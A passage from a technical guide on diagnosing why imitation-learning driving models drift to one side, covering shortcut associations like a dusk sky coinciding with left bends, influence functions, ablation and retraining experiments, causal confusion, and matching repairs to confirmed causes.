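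Too much resampling can make a model drive less smoothly because, as Samak and colleagues point out, it needs many straight examples. Resampling can also strengthen a pull to one side. If 90 of 100 images show straight driving, 8 a left turn and 2 a right turn, the average label is 0.06, counting left as +1 and right as −1. Repeating every turn ten times raises the average to 60/190, or 0.32, about five times as far to the left. Developers should therefore balance left and right turns as well. *Learning On-Road Visual Control for Self-Driving Vehicles with Auxiliary Tasks* (2018), which also used the Udacity simulator, repeated images with steering angles above 5 degrees five times and those above 10 degrees ten times, but it also mirrored every frame.

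### How correct labels create a shortcut

Suppose that the invented car's training data consists of 10,000 short clips, and that 400 of them have a dusk tint. Every label is correct:

| Clips | Left bend | No left bend | Share of left bends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk tint | 320 | 80 | 80% |
| No dusk tint | 2,400 | 7,200 | 25% |

Odds measure how much the tint helps predict a left bend. The odds of a left bend are 320 to 80, or 4, with the tint and 2,400 to 7,200, or 1/3, without it, so the tint multiplies the odds by 12. Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds because independent pieces of evidence then add up. On that scale, the tint adds ln 12, or about 2.5.

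A model that fits these clips well combines the tint with what it can see of the road. If the two are independent pieces of evidence, the tint has this effect:

| What the road shows | Chance of a left bend without the tint | With the tint |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly no left bend | 0.25% | 2.9% |
| Probably no left bend | 1.5% | 15% |
| Unclear | 50% | 92% |
| Clearly a left bend | 99.75% | 99.98% |

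The tint matters little when the road is in plain view and most when the road is ambiguous, for instance just before the top of a hill or where the lane markings have worn away. Dusk makes this worse because the road is also harder to see.

This is enough to explain a steady pull on a straight road. Suppose that the model outputs the average of the possible curvatures, weighted by probability, and that a typical left bend has a radius of 200 metres, or a curvature of 0.005 per metre. On a road that looks straight, the tint raises the probability the model assigns to a left bend from 1.5% to 15%. The output then shifts to the left by about 0.14 × 0.005, or 0.0007 per metre, which matches the change the engineers measured when they recoloured the sky.

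The fault barely changes the average error. Only 4% of the clips have the tint, so a bias of 0.0007 per metre in those clips can raise the average error over all clips by at most 0.000028 per metre. With the random steering differences assumed earlier, the average error is about 0.005 per metre, so the increase is at most 0.6%. As with any shortcut, relying on the tint even improves the score on held-out clips from the same collection.

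Resampling by steering angle doesn't remove the association. If developers repeat the left bends until they make up half the data, the share of left bends rises to 91% with the tint and 47% without it, but the odds of a left bend are still 12 times higher with the tint. Adding a mirrored copy of every clip would work better, because half of the bends under a dusk sky would then go right. However, a network can recognize a mirrored clip by which side of the road traffic drives on. It could learn that a dusk sky means left in right-hand traffic and right in left-hand traffic, and it would then still pull left on real roads. The invented car's developers did not mirror their clips, because that would have taught the car to drive on the wrong side.

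The same mechanism appears in the story of the coloured sky and in the planner in *PlanT 2.0*, which learned that a car at an angle to its lane had a clear road ahead. The cue can also be a non-camera input, such as the next target point on a navigation route.

### Shortcuts in robot data

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied how data collection creates such associations. A robot policy, the equivalent of a driving model, is a network that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. The researchers examined Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot recordings that many laboratories made separately. When they told three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon task appeared in one laboratory's recordings and the can in another's,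 and the policies apparently relied on the look of the scene rather than the instruction.

To measure how varied a set of recordings is, the researchers took the first image of each one and used existing image networks to convert it into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. They then compared these lists in pairs:

diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t × d²)

where d is the distance between the lists for two images from the same set, and t controls how close two images must be to count as similar. If all images are identical, the diversity is 1. A second measure, disparity, uses the same formula for pairs of images from different sets. The ratio of disparity to diversity indicates fragmentation, which is high when the data consists of tight clusters that lie far apart.

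Open X-Embodiment scored far lower on diversity than ordinary image collections. DROID, a newer robot dataset designed to be more varied, still scored several orders of magnitude below them. But the exponential in the score exaggerates such gaps. With t = 20, the value the researchers used for this comparison, a set scores about 7 if every pair has a squared distance of 0.1, and about 22,000 if every pair has a squared distance of 0.5.

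Combining sets of recordings can link two things that are unrelated within each set. Suppose one driving team records 90% of its clips at dusk and 90% of its clips in left bends, with no relation between the two. Another team records 10% of its clips at dusk and 10% in left bends, again with no relation. If a developer combines equal numbers of clips from both teams, 82% of the dusk clips show a left bend, compared with 18% of the clips recorded at other times.

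Xing and colleagues calculate the strength of this link for two sets that have nothing in common:

link = 4 / (C + 4)

A link of 1 means that the relevant feature can be predicted perfectly from the irrelevant one, and 0 means that the irrelevant feature gives no information about it. C is the variety of both features within each set, measured in bits and added up across the sets. If each set contains only one camera angle and one task, C is 0 and the link is 1. If each contains four equally common angles and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3.

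The researchers also give an upper limit for overlapping sets, which reaches zero when every value occurs in both. This limit is too optimistic if the proportions differ. In the example, both driving teams recorded some dusk clips and some left bends, yet their combined data still links the two. Engineers therefore need to compare how often each combination occurs, not just check whether it occurs.

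In an experiment with a real robot arm, researchers trained a policy on one task filmed from one camera position and another task filmed from a second position. When they swapped the camera positions, the policy succeeded in only 20% of trials and often performed the task it had learned from that camera position. After they added recordings of a third object filmed from both positions, people rating the policy's behaviour found no sign of this shortcut, and success rose to 75%. Creating artificial images from the other camera position raised success to 55%.

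More variety did not always help. In a simulation, the researchers increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. Success in unfamiliar combinations fell to zero because the position now revealed the task. Similarly, recording under ten kinds of sky won't help a driving model if each sky was recorded on a different road.

These experiments used robot arms at a table, where a shortcut made the robot do the wrong task rather than pull slightly to one side. Xing and colleagues also did not identify the specific shortcuts that policies learn from the full collection. Developers can use their measures to see that a dataset makes shortcuts likely, but they need to examine the data more closely to find a particular one.

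### Tabulating steering against the scene

Engineers can begin by listing the attributes of every clip, such as time of day, weather, position of the sun, type of road, place, driver and recording device. For each attribute, they make a table of counts like the one for the dusk tint and calculate how much the attribute changes the odds of a left bend. They should do the same for right bends and compare the average signed curvature, because counting bends misses a slight but constant lean to one side.

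Some strong associations are harmless, such as the one between a left bend and a sign that warns of it. An attribute is suspect if it can't affect the road, is strongly associated with turning and occurs in enough clips for a network to learn from.

An association in the training data matters even if it arose by chance, because a network can learn a coincidence as easily as a real relationship. In most statistics, a small sample is a reason to doubt that an association holds more widely, but here the sample is the data the network learned from.

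For the invented car, sky colour stands out at once. When the engineers add the route to the table, they find that most dusk clips come from an evening test drive that circled the city anticlockwise. This is the same problem as the one-way circuit, but it affects only the clips from one time of day.

### Searching for groups with a signed error

The table covers one attribute at a time, but a cue may matter only in combination with another. Engineers can have a program search for groups of recordings in which the model steers too far to one side. A decision tree is a simple way to do this. The program tries every attribute, splits the recordings by the one that best separates leftward from rightward errors, and repeats this within each resulting group.

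On held-out clips from the training collection, the model's average signed error at dusk may be close to zero because it steers too far left on straight roads and not far enough left on left bends, and the two errors cancel. Engineers should therefore compare dusk and midday clips with the same road curvature, or use recordings from roads where dusk and left bends don't go together.

For the invented car, the engineers use the human-driven recordings from the replays. The program separates dusk from midday, then divides the dusk recordings by how far ahead the road is visible. The average error is +0.0018 per metre where the view is shorter than 50 metres, which is a third of the time, and +0.0006 elsewhere. A shortcut that matters most when the road is ambiguous would produce this pattern.

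Chance findings are much more likely here than with a few splits chosen by hand, because ten yes-or-no attributes already produce 1,160 groups defined by up to three of them. Engineers should search one half of the drives and check the result on the other half.

If nobody recorded the attribute that matters, engineers can group images by the network's activations and look at the groups with the largest signed errors. These groups have no labels, so a person has to work out what the images in each one have in common.

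### Tracing the pull to training examples

Influence functions approach the question from the other side. They estimate how the model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more or less, without training the model again. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, give the standard formula:

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

In a drift investigation, f would be the curvature the model outputs on straight roads at dusk, and z would be a training clip. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) describes how the model's error on that clip changes with each model parameter, and ∇f describes how the dusk steering changes with each parameter. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error, accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each parameter. A positive influence means that giving the clip more weight would steer the car further left. Removing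 one of the n clips changes f by about −1/n times that clip's influence.

Suppose a model has a single parameter and always outputs the average of ten curvature labels, which is 0.002 per metre. If one of the labels is 0.011, its influence on the output is 0.011 − 0.002, or 0.009. The formula predicts that removing this label lowers the output by 0.0009. The output actually falls by 0.0010, because the other nine labels average 0.001.

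The approximation is much rougher for a large network. *TUCO* (2026) states that the formula requires parameters that minimize the training error, an error smooth enough to have second derivatives, and an invertible H. Real networks rarely satisfy all three conditions exactly.

The method also requires a lot of computation. For a model with ten billion parameters, H would have 10²⁰ entries, so practical methods compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers and approximate H from those. Even then, Agia and colleagues estimate that processing a full dataset takes about as much computing as training the model. In *ATHENA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the standard calculation for a robot model with billions of parameters took 8,054.6 hours of graphics-processor time, or almost a year on one processor. Faster approximations cut this to 25.7 hours. The datasets in that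 study each contained less than ten hours of demonstrations, far less than a fleet of cars records in a day.

One experiment in *CUPID* closely resembles the dusk problem. A robot arm had to take a book from a shelf. It could pull the book out horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. The training data contained equal numbers of both movements, all of them successful, but the horizontal ones occurred more often in front of a white background. When the researchers tested the robot in front of a white background, it often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and the top book fell. The robot succeeded in 11 of 25 trials.

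The researchers scored each demonstration by how much it had contributed to the robot's failures and successes. Demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of a white background were especially harmful. After the researchers used these scores to choose the training data and trained again, the robot succeeded in 84% of trials, with 21 successes instead of 11. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Another method, which compared how successful and failed attempts looked, identified the stacked book as the cause. The book was present when the robot failed, but the background had caused the wrong movement.

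In *DataMIL*, Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025) estimate how each training example affects a model's performance. In the simplest version, they train many models on random parts of the data, measure each model's performance, and fit a score to every example so that the scores of the included examples add up to that performance. For larger models, they calculate how performance responds to the weight of each example by working backwards through training. This is faster, but it still takes several times as much computation as training the model once.

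Dass and colleagues found that influence scores for single examples are noisy, because each example has only a tiny effect. Scores for whole recordings were more reliable on very large datasets. Engineers investigating drift should therefore add up the influence of all clips from a drive, or of all clips with the same sky and bend. They also found that the most helpful and most harmful examples often looked alike, so engineers can't pick out the harmful ones by eye.

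In *PAD*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores on driving planners. They ranked simulated training drives by their estimated value to a planner, divided them into five equal groups, and retrained the planner with each group left out in turn. The planner trained on all the drives scored 84.31 out of 100. Removing either of the two lowest-valued groups improved the score, by 0.70 and 1.41 points, and removing the highest-valued group lowered it by 1.30. The influence scores therefore predicted whether a large group of drives helped or harmed the planner. However, the test measured general driving quality, so the result is not direct evidence about a pull to one side.

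A drive's score for one planner barely predicted its score for another. Across 208,413 drives, the correlation between the rankings for different planners was at most 0.107. Of the drives in the top quarter for either of any two planners, about 15% were in the top quarter for both, compared with 14% expected by chance. The researchers conclude that the value of a drive depends on the planner that learns from it. Noise in the individual scores could produce the same result, but under either explanation, engineers need to calculate influence for the drifting model itself. In *CUPID*, data chosen for a small policy also improved a much larger one, but the full dataset in that study contained clumsy movements and unreliable strategies that would harm almost any policy.

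Adding up influence scores also ignores how examples interact. If the system learns the same shortcut from 320 clips, removing one changes almost nothing because it can still learn the shortcut from the other 319. The sum can underestimate or overestimate the effect of removing all 320.

For the invented car, the engineers calculate how each of the 10,000 clips influences the steering on straight dusk roads. Among the 200 clips with the strongest leftward influence, 150 are dusk clips with a left bend. Dusk clips make up 4% of the full set, so a random 200 would include about eight. The result agrees with the tables and the replays, but it remains an estimate until the engineers train a model without those clips.

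### Associations that someone planted

An association can also be deliberate. In data poisoning, someone adds or alters training examples so that the model learns to respond to a cue they chose. The model may drive normally whenever the cue is absent, so ordinary tests can miss the association. The network learns planted and accidental associations in the same way, so engineers have to check where the data came from to tell them apart.

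To tell whether an association is accidental or planted, engineers need a provenance record showing who recorded each clip, with which device and when, and who changed it afterwards. A digital fingerprint taken at the time of recording shows whether the file has changed since. Accidental associations usually have an ordinary explanation in this record, such as a season, a route or a driver's habit. Engineers have more reason to suspect tampering if the relevant clips all come from one outside supplier or account, if someone edited them after recording, or if their labels don't match the path recomputed from the raw sensor data. These signs aren't proof, since a supplier may simply have worked in one town in one season, and a careful attacker could avoid the last sign by leaving the labels correct.

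Some published methods for detecting planted training data look for examples with an unusually strong influence on the behaviour in question. Others look for a small cluster of examples that the network processes differently from similar examples, or for a small change to the input that pushes the steering the same way in almost any scene. All of these methods can also pick up accidental shortcuts, so they can show engineers which clips to investigate but not whether someone planted them.

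Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IF-CPS*, tested how well influence functions find faulty demonstrations that the researchers had added. They used six small simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and regulating a building's temperature, with 100 demonstrations each. They measured the chance that a faulty demonstration ranks above a good one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When 10% of the building demonstrations were faulty, that chance was 0.50 with the standard formula and 0.92 with a version adapted to control systems. On a simulated moon landing with the same share of faults, it was 0.68 with the standard formula and 0.67 with the adapted one.

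The adapted version did better in 18 of 24 comparisons, but each comparison used only three training runs, and some results varied widely between runs. The adapted version was also less consistent when 15% or 20% of the demonstrations were faulty. The controllers were tiny compared with a driving model, so success on these tasks is weak evidence that the method would find planted clips in a fleet's recordings.

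The dusk clips in the invented car's training data have an ordinary origin. The developer's own test cars recorded them over several weeks, the files match their original fingerprints, and the recomputed paths agree with the labels. The drivers took the ring road anticlockwise every evening because their depot was on that side of the road.

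## Removing inputs and retraining to confirm the cause

The replays, the tables of clips and the influence scores all suggest that the invented car drifts because a dusk sky coincided with left bends in its training data. Engineers can confirm this by ablation, which means removing one input, component or portion of training data to see whether a behaviour disappears. They can remove an input from the finished model or train a new model without the suspect input or data.

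### Removing an input from a finished model

Removing an input from a finished model takes minutes. Engineers cover a camera or part of the image, fix the speed reading at one value, overwrite the earlier video frames or withhold the route. They then rerun the same recordings and compare the signed curvature error. Masking for a saliency map works the same way on a smaller scale.

When engineers remove an input, the network still has to receive something in its place. A speed of zero indicates that the car is standing still, not that its speed is unknown. Replacing all the earlier frames with copies of the current one also indicates a stationary car. Blacking out the sky creates a scene that no camera recorded. If the steering changes, the network may have lost information it was using, or it may be reacting to an input unlike any in its training.

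Two experiments on VAD, a planner that outputs a path for the next three seconds, show how large this second effect can be. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting the speed input of a small version to zero raised the average path error from 0.74 to 6.94 metres. Halving the speed raised the error to 3.80 metres, and increasing it by half raised it to 4.08. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared versions of a larger VAD model. The error was 1.25 metres for the version without any data on the car's own motion and 0.37 for the version with full access to it. The models differ in size, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the error is far smaller when a planner is trained without its speed than when it suddenly receives a false one. Most of the 6.94 metres probably comes from the false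 reading.

A control condition helps separate the two effects. Suppose engineers black out the sky in the invented car's dusk recordings, and the average curvature error moves from +0.0010 to −0.0005 per metre, a change of 0.0015, which is larger than the whole drift. In the midday recordings, which have no dusk tint, the same black patch moves the error from +0.0001 to −0.0007, a change of 0.0008. If the patch disturbs the model equally in both cases, the tint accounts for the remaining 0.0007, which matches the result of recolouring the sky.

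A small effect from removing an input is easier to interpret than a large one. When Li and colleagues replaced every camera image with a blank one, VAD could no longer detect anything around the car, yet its planned paths were hardly worse. Blank images are very unlike the images VAD was trained on, which could by itself have made the paths much worse. Since it didn't, the planner was making little use of the cameras on those recordings.

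### Training a new model without the suspect

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a remedy for image classifiers, called remove-and-retrain. Researchers blank out the suspect pixels in both the training and test images, then train a new network. Because this network has seen blank areas in training, a drop in accuracy means the missing pixels held useful information. Researchers also need a comparison network trained with the same number of random pixels blanked out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this one of the more defensible tests of its kind, but notes that the computation needed for retraining has limited it to small-scale use.

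How long a driving model takes to retrain depends on its size. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) trained TransFuser v6, which steers using cameras, lidar and radar, in about a week on four graphics processors. Three training runs with an input and three without it would take about six weeks on those processors. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained PlanT 2.0, which receives a list of objects instead of images, in about six hours on two processors, so the same comparison would take about a day and a half. Engineers could save time by continuing to train the drifting model without the suspect data. But that model would start with parameters learned from the suspect data, so if the drift remained, they would not know whether the remaining data also contributed to it.

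*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) points out that the retraining test measures a network with new parameters, not the original one. Engineers therefore need two results: retraining shows whether training with the suspect input or data produces drift, and removing the input at test time shows whether the released model responds to it.

A new network can also replace the missing input with another that carries the same information. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* notes that if several inputs are completely redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed. PlanT 2.0 may be an example from driving, since it apparently relied on the speed limit in place of its own speed.

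For the invented car, cropping out the sky and retraining might therefore not remove the drift, because dusk light also colours the road and other cars. The engineers could then wrongly conclude that the sky had no effect. It is better to leave the sky in the images and change the data so that a dusk sky no longer coincides with left bends. Other signs of dusk then stop predicting left bends too.

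### Models that steered towards points on the route

Retraining helped explain why the best imitation-learning models completed most of their long routes in the CARLA simulator, even though such models tend to accumulate steering errors. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, traced their success to how the models received their route. Developers gave them target points, map positions in the centre of the lane that were about 30 metres apart on average.

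The researchers trained two versions of a model called TransFuser. One received the next target point. The other received a plain command, such as to follow the lane or turn right at the next intersection, which contains no position. They also trained the command version with extra images from a shifted and rotated camera, a common way to teach a model to recover from errors. They trained each version with three seeds and tested each resulting model three times on 16 routes in two unfamiliar towns. The table gives the averages, with the standard deviation between training seeds:

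| Route input | Shifted images | Route completed (%) | Deviations per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target point | No | 84 ± 7 | 0.00 |
| Command | No | 56 ± 12 | 0.86 |
| Command | Yes | 54 ± 4 | 0.99 |

A deviation means that the car took a wrong turn or ended up more than 30 metres from its lane. Route completion fell by 28 points, with a standard error of about 8, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The overall driving score, which is the main measure, also includes penalties for collisions and other violations. It fell only from 39 to 32, about one standard error, so that drop on its own could be due to chance.

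The result also held for AIM, a simpler model that uses no lidar. Without target points, its route completion fell from 86 to 50 and its deviations rose from 0 to 0.96 per kilometre. Its driving score hardly changed, at 26 with target points and 27 without.

These results show that the models needed the target points, but a model that used them sensibly would need them too. To find out how the models used them, Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane. The planned path then headed for the nearest target point. The expert in the training data had always driven through these points, so steering at them reliably matched the labels. When the point was close, this brought the car back to the lane centre and removed its accumulated error. When the researchers steered the car onto the pavement in one test, the models with target points drove back to the lane, while the command version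 got stuck.

The same behaviour was dangerous when the point was far away. If the point lay beyond a bend, the planned path cut across the bend towards it. At night in one of the unfamiliar towns, TransFuser and another model, TCP, both drove into the opposing lane this way.

When the researchers' final model steered by more than one degree, it steered to the same side as the target point 92% of the time, compared with 93% for the expert. A simple correlation would therefore not have revealed the fault.

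Part of the problem was that TransFuser divided its surroundings into a grid but averaged the whole grid before planning, which discarded much of the information about where things were. In one scene where the planned path ignored the bend, the network's own map of the road was still quite accurate. The researchers replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder, which can draw on individual grid cells. Route completion rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding the shifted images reduced those collisions to 0.10 per kilometre. The new decoder also followed the road in scenes where the old one had cut the bend.

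All of this took place in simulation, at less than 35 km/h and with accurately mapped target points. On a real road, an error in the map or in the car's estimated position could place the points to one side of the lane centre. A model that steers toward the points would drift to that side even if its cameras worked perfectly. Engineers can test for this by shifting the points sideways by 20 centimetres in a replay and checking whether the path shifts too.

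Nguyen and colleagues found that even with its better decoder, TransFuser++, the improved model from the 2023 study, still steered aggressively towards a target point in a neighbouring lane, regardless of traffic. If the point was far away or behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout, the planned path could fail completely. They blamed two features of the design: a single point gives too little information about the manoeuvre ahead, and the model received it only in a small final network, after processing the scene.

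They removed that small network and supplied the target point together with the scene information. The driving score on long routes rose from 34.1 to 40.7, a gain of more than three standard errors. They then gave the model three points (the previous, current and next one), and the score rose to 42.1. That second gain is smaller than its standard error, but the same change clearly improved the score on a set of short routes, from 87.3 to 89.3. However, route deviations became more common, because the shortcut had made the model steer hard back towards the points after leaving the route. This had hidden how poorly the model otherwise recovered from its errors.

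### Models that copy their own past motion

A model can also mistake an effect of a driving action for its cause, an error called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with an imagined car whose camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light and braking almost always occur together. A model trained on them can learn to brake only when the light is on, so on the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is covered during training, the model has to learn from the road. A typical symptom of causal confusion is that a model drives worse when it has more information.

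The researchers produced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the model's input, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the model given this number predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than one without it, but scored lower when it played. The researchers also cite an experiment by others in the near-photorealistic world of the game *GTA V*. A driving model that received the car's past positions had a lower error on held-out recordings than one that didn't (0.834 against 0.989), but it drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30). The number of interventions varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.79 and 0.78 respectively.

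Copying works well on recordings because a driver's steering barely changes from one moment to the next. A simple calculation shows how it can turn a tiny bias into a drift. Suppose that the curvature a model outputs consists of a share c of its previous curvature, a share 1 − c of the correct curvature, and a constant bias b. On recordings of human driving, the previous curvature is the human's, so the output is wrong only by b. When the model itself steers, part of each error carries over into the next step, and the total approaches

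closed-loop bias = b / (1 − c)

When c is 0.9, the bias becomes ten times as large. A bias of 0.00006 per metre, a tenth of the 0.1-degree steering bias used earlier, would then leave the car the same 12 centimetres off centre, but an open-loop test would show only a tenth of the error.

Removing the past steering command from the inputs may not stop the copying. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that models commonly infer their past actions from earlier video frames, a problem researchers have also called "copycat", "inertia" and "causal confusion". *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats copying as a specific but widespread form of causal confusion. To test for it, engineers have to retrain without the earlier frames as well, then compare the models with and without those frames in a closed-loop test. Testing on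 held-out recordings is not enough. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) explains that a copying model has a low error on both training and validation data.

The car's current speed can have a similar effect. In nuScenes, a widely used set of real driving recordings, the car drives straight ahead in about 74% of the data, where continuing as before is usually right. Li and colleagues tested a small network that received the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and a driving command, but no images. Its average path error was 0.35 metres, slightly lower than the full VAD planner's 0.37 metres. However, 2.93% of the small network's paths crossed the edge of the road, compared with 1.59% for UniAD, another camera-based planner that also received the car's motion.

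These figures come from open-loop tests, so they don't show that a planner needs its current speed as an input to drive well. VAD's error of 1.25 metres without motion data may overstate how much its driving suffers, since copying the car's motion lowers the error on recordings. Gerstenecker and colleagues found in preliminary tests that adding the current speed to PlanT 2.0 harmed its driving more than it helped, and they attributed this to causal confusion.

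Other developers keep speed as an input but limit its influence. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, argue that planners rely too much on speed because they mix it into their description of the scene early on. Their model makes one plan from the scene without that mixing and another mainly from the car's motion, then combines the two. *CausalVAD*'s training method aims to weaken such shortcuts throughout the network. With the speed set to zero, the resulting model had an error of 4.80 metres, compared with 6.94 for the original. In both models, though, the error was still about nine times as large as in normal operation.

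de Haan and colleagues also devised a way to test many removals after a single training run. During training, they switched inputs off at random and told the network which ones were off:

output = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the list of inputs, G is a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. The network learns to work with every combination, so none is unfamiliar later. The researchers then ran the model with different combinations and fitted a score to each input to find which combination performed best. A driving team with five suspect inputs could measure the offset for all 32 combinations this way. However, the masked model is not the one in the car. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* also notes that the original demonstrations used simplified environments with a misleading input added on purpose.

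### Separating data, code and training seed

Two releases of a driving model usually differ in their training data, training code and seed, so a team that compares only the finished models can't tell which difference caused a drift. The team has to change them one at a time, as Nguyen and colleagues did in part of their study. Before changing the model, they changed only the expert program that produced the training drives and kept the amount of data fixed. The score on long routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1.

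Before making such a comparison, engineers should retrain the old release from its archived data and code and check that it behaves as it did before, because it may not. Jaeger and colleagues submitted the published versions of several leading models to CARLA's official test and found much lower scores than their developers had reported. Interfuser scored 34 instead of 76, and TCP, which they had retrained, scored 48 instead of 70. They considered these gaps too large to be ordinary variation between runs. Some detail missing from the published code, data or settings must have affected the scores, and a company's own archive can also lack such details.

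For the invented car, the engineers train models with all four combinations of old and new data and old and new code, using three seeds for each. The new data includes the evening drives on the ring road, and the old data doesn't. They run every model through the same rebuilt dusk scenes, after checking that the released model settles 0.21 metres to the left there, as it does on the road. These are the average offsets to the left, in metres:

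| Training data | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| New | 0.19 | 0.21 |

To judge the differences, they need to know how much the offset varies when only the seed changes. Suppose that its standard deviation is 0.03 metres. With three runs in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

√(0.03² / 3 + 0.03² / 3) ≈ 0.024 metres

The new data adds 0.16 metres with either version of the code, which is more than six standard errors. The new code adds 0.02 metres, which could easily be due to chance.

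Measuring the effect of the seed requires separate training runs, because testing one trained model ten times only measures that model more precisely. Road tests would also add too much noise, because 16 dusk drives in the swap test left a measurement error of 0.045 metres, which is larger than the variation the seed causes.

The new data contains much besides the suspect clips, so the engineers still have to remove the coincidence itself. They should not delete all 400 dusk clips, because the new model would then meet a dusk sky for the first time in the test. Instead, they keep the 80 dusk clips without a left bend and 27 of the 320 with one. Left bends now make up 25% of the dusk clips, the same share as in other light. As a control, they train a second group of models without 293 randomly chosen left-bend clips from other times of day:

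| Training clips | Dusk offset (m, left) | Fall (m) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.21 | |
| Without 293 left bends at dusk | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Without 293 left bends in other light | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The fall of 0.17 metres is about seven standard errors, which is strong evidence that the coincidence caused most of the drift. The fall of 0.03 metres in the control group is only 1.2 standard errors. Changing only the seeds would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, more than 20% of the time. The engineers would need about 16 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 0.03 metres.

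The result also agrees reasonably well with the replays. Recolouring the sky removed 0.0007 per metre of curvature error, which corresponds to 14 centimetres at the assumed correction strength. Removing the coincidence should therefore have left an offset of about 7 centimetres. The measured offset was 4 centimetres, and the difference is only slightly more than the combined uncertainty of the two estimates.

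This calculation assumes the seed's standard deviation is known, for example from many earlier training runs. If the engineers have to estimate it from the six runs they are comparing, the estimate will be rough, so they should require a difference of almost three standard errors, or 7 centimetres. The fall of 17 centimetres exceeds that threshold too.

### When several causes interact

The effects of two causes often can't simply be added together. If a car settles 20 centimetres off centre, the earlier formula for the resting offset shows that halving the bias reduces the offset to 10 centimetres, and so does doubling the correction. Making both changes leaves an offset of 5 centimetres, although adding the two reductions would predict none. The improvements in *CausalVAD* overlapped in a similar way. One new component reduced the average path error by 0.11 metres and another by 0.17, but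 together they reduced it by only 0.20.

Either of two causes can also be enough to produce the drift on its own. Suppose lit street lamps coincided with left bends as often as the dusk sky did. Removing either pattern from the training data might leave the drift almost unchanged, because the network could still learn from the other. A team that tested them separately would wrongly rule out both.

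Opposite errors can also hide each other. If a label fault moves the car 10 centimetres to the right and a shortcut moves it 30 centimetres to the left, the car drives 20 centimetres left of its path. Correcting the labels increases the drift to 30 centimetres, and the team may blame the corrected labels.

The apparent size of an effect can depend on the test route. In the study by Jaeger and colleagues, the new decoder raised TransFuser's driving score by 17 points on routes in towns where the model had trained, but by only 4 in unfamiliar towns. Engineers should therefore measure the effect of every removal on the same dusk scenes where they found the drift.

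With two suspected causes, engineers need four groups of models: one with both causes present, one without the first, one without the second and one without either. The interaction is the difference between the effect of removing both causes and the sum of the effects of removing each alone. With three runs per group, its standard error is 0.035 metres, compared with 0.024 for a difference between two groups, so measuring it equally well takes twice as many runs per group.

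Testing every combination of ten suspected inputs would require training 1,024 models, which is too many for any team. Engineers can instead begin by removing all ten inputs and retraining. If the drift remains, they have missed a cause. If it disappears, they restore each input by itself and retrain. Any input that brings the drift back is enough to cause it on its own. If none does, they restore the inputs in pairs.

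## Repairing the model and checking the repair

Once engineers have confirmed why a car drifts, they can choose a repair that removes the cause. Other repairs may centre the car on the test route but leave the cause in place, so the drift returns when conditions change.

### Matching the repair to the cause

| Confirmed cause | Repair | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty training labels | Correct the program that computes the labels, relabel every recording and retrain | Adding recordings with the same fault |
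| A coincidence in correctly labelled data | Collect or reweight recordings until the coincidence disappears | Balancing left and right bends only over the whole dataset |
| Too little variety in the light | Record in other light, or recolour training images | Recolouring the sky but not the rest of the scene |
| An input that the model copies | Remove the input or limit its influence | Leaving in another input with the same information |
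| A network that discards information it needs | Change the architecture | Collecting more data of the same kind |

comma.ai's improved localizer is an example of the first repair. The invented car needs the second, because its dusk clips mostly show left bends. Deleting 293 of those clips confirmed the cause, but it left only 107 dusk clips, which is very few for a car that drives home at dusk all winter.

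Reweighting keeps all 400. During training, each dusk clip with a left bend counts as 0.3125 of a clip, and each of the others counts as 3.75. The total weight is still 400, but left bends now make up 25% of it, as they do in other light. The disadvantage is that 80 clips carry three quarters of the weight. A common measure of how much information weighted data contains is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

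400² / (320 × 0.3125² + 80 × 3.75²) ≈ 138

The 400 clips are therefore worth about 138 equally weighted ones.

New recordings avoid this loss, but ordinary dusk drives weaken the link between dusk and left bends only slowly. If a quarter of the new clips show left bends, adding 3,600 of them still leaves the share of left bends at dusk at 30.5%. If the engineers add only clips without a left bend, 880 are enough to bring the share down to 25%. These clips should come from many roads and contain right bends in the usual proportion, or a dusk sky will start to predict right bends instead.

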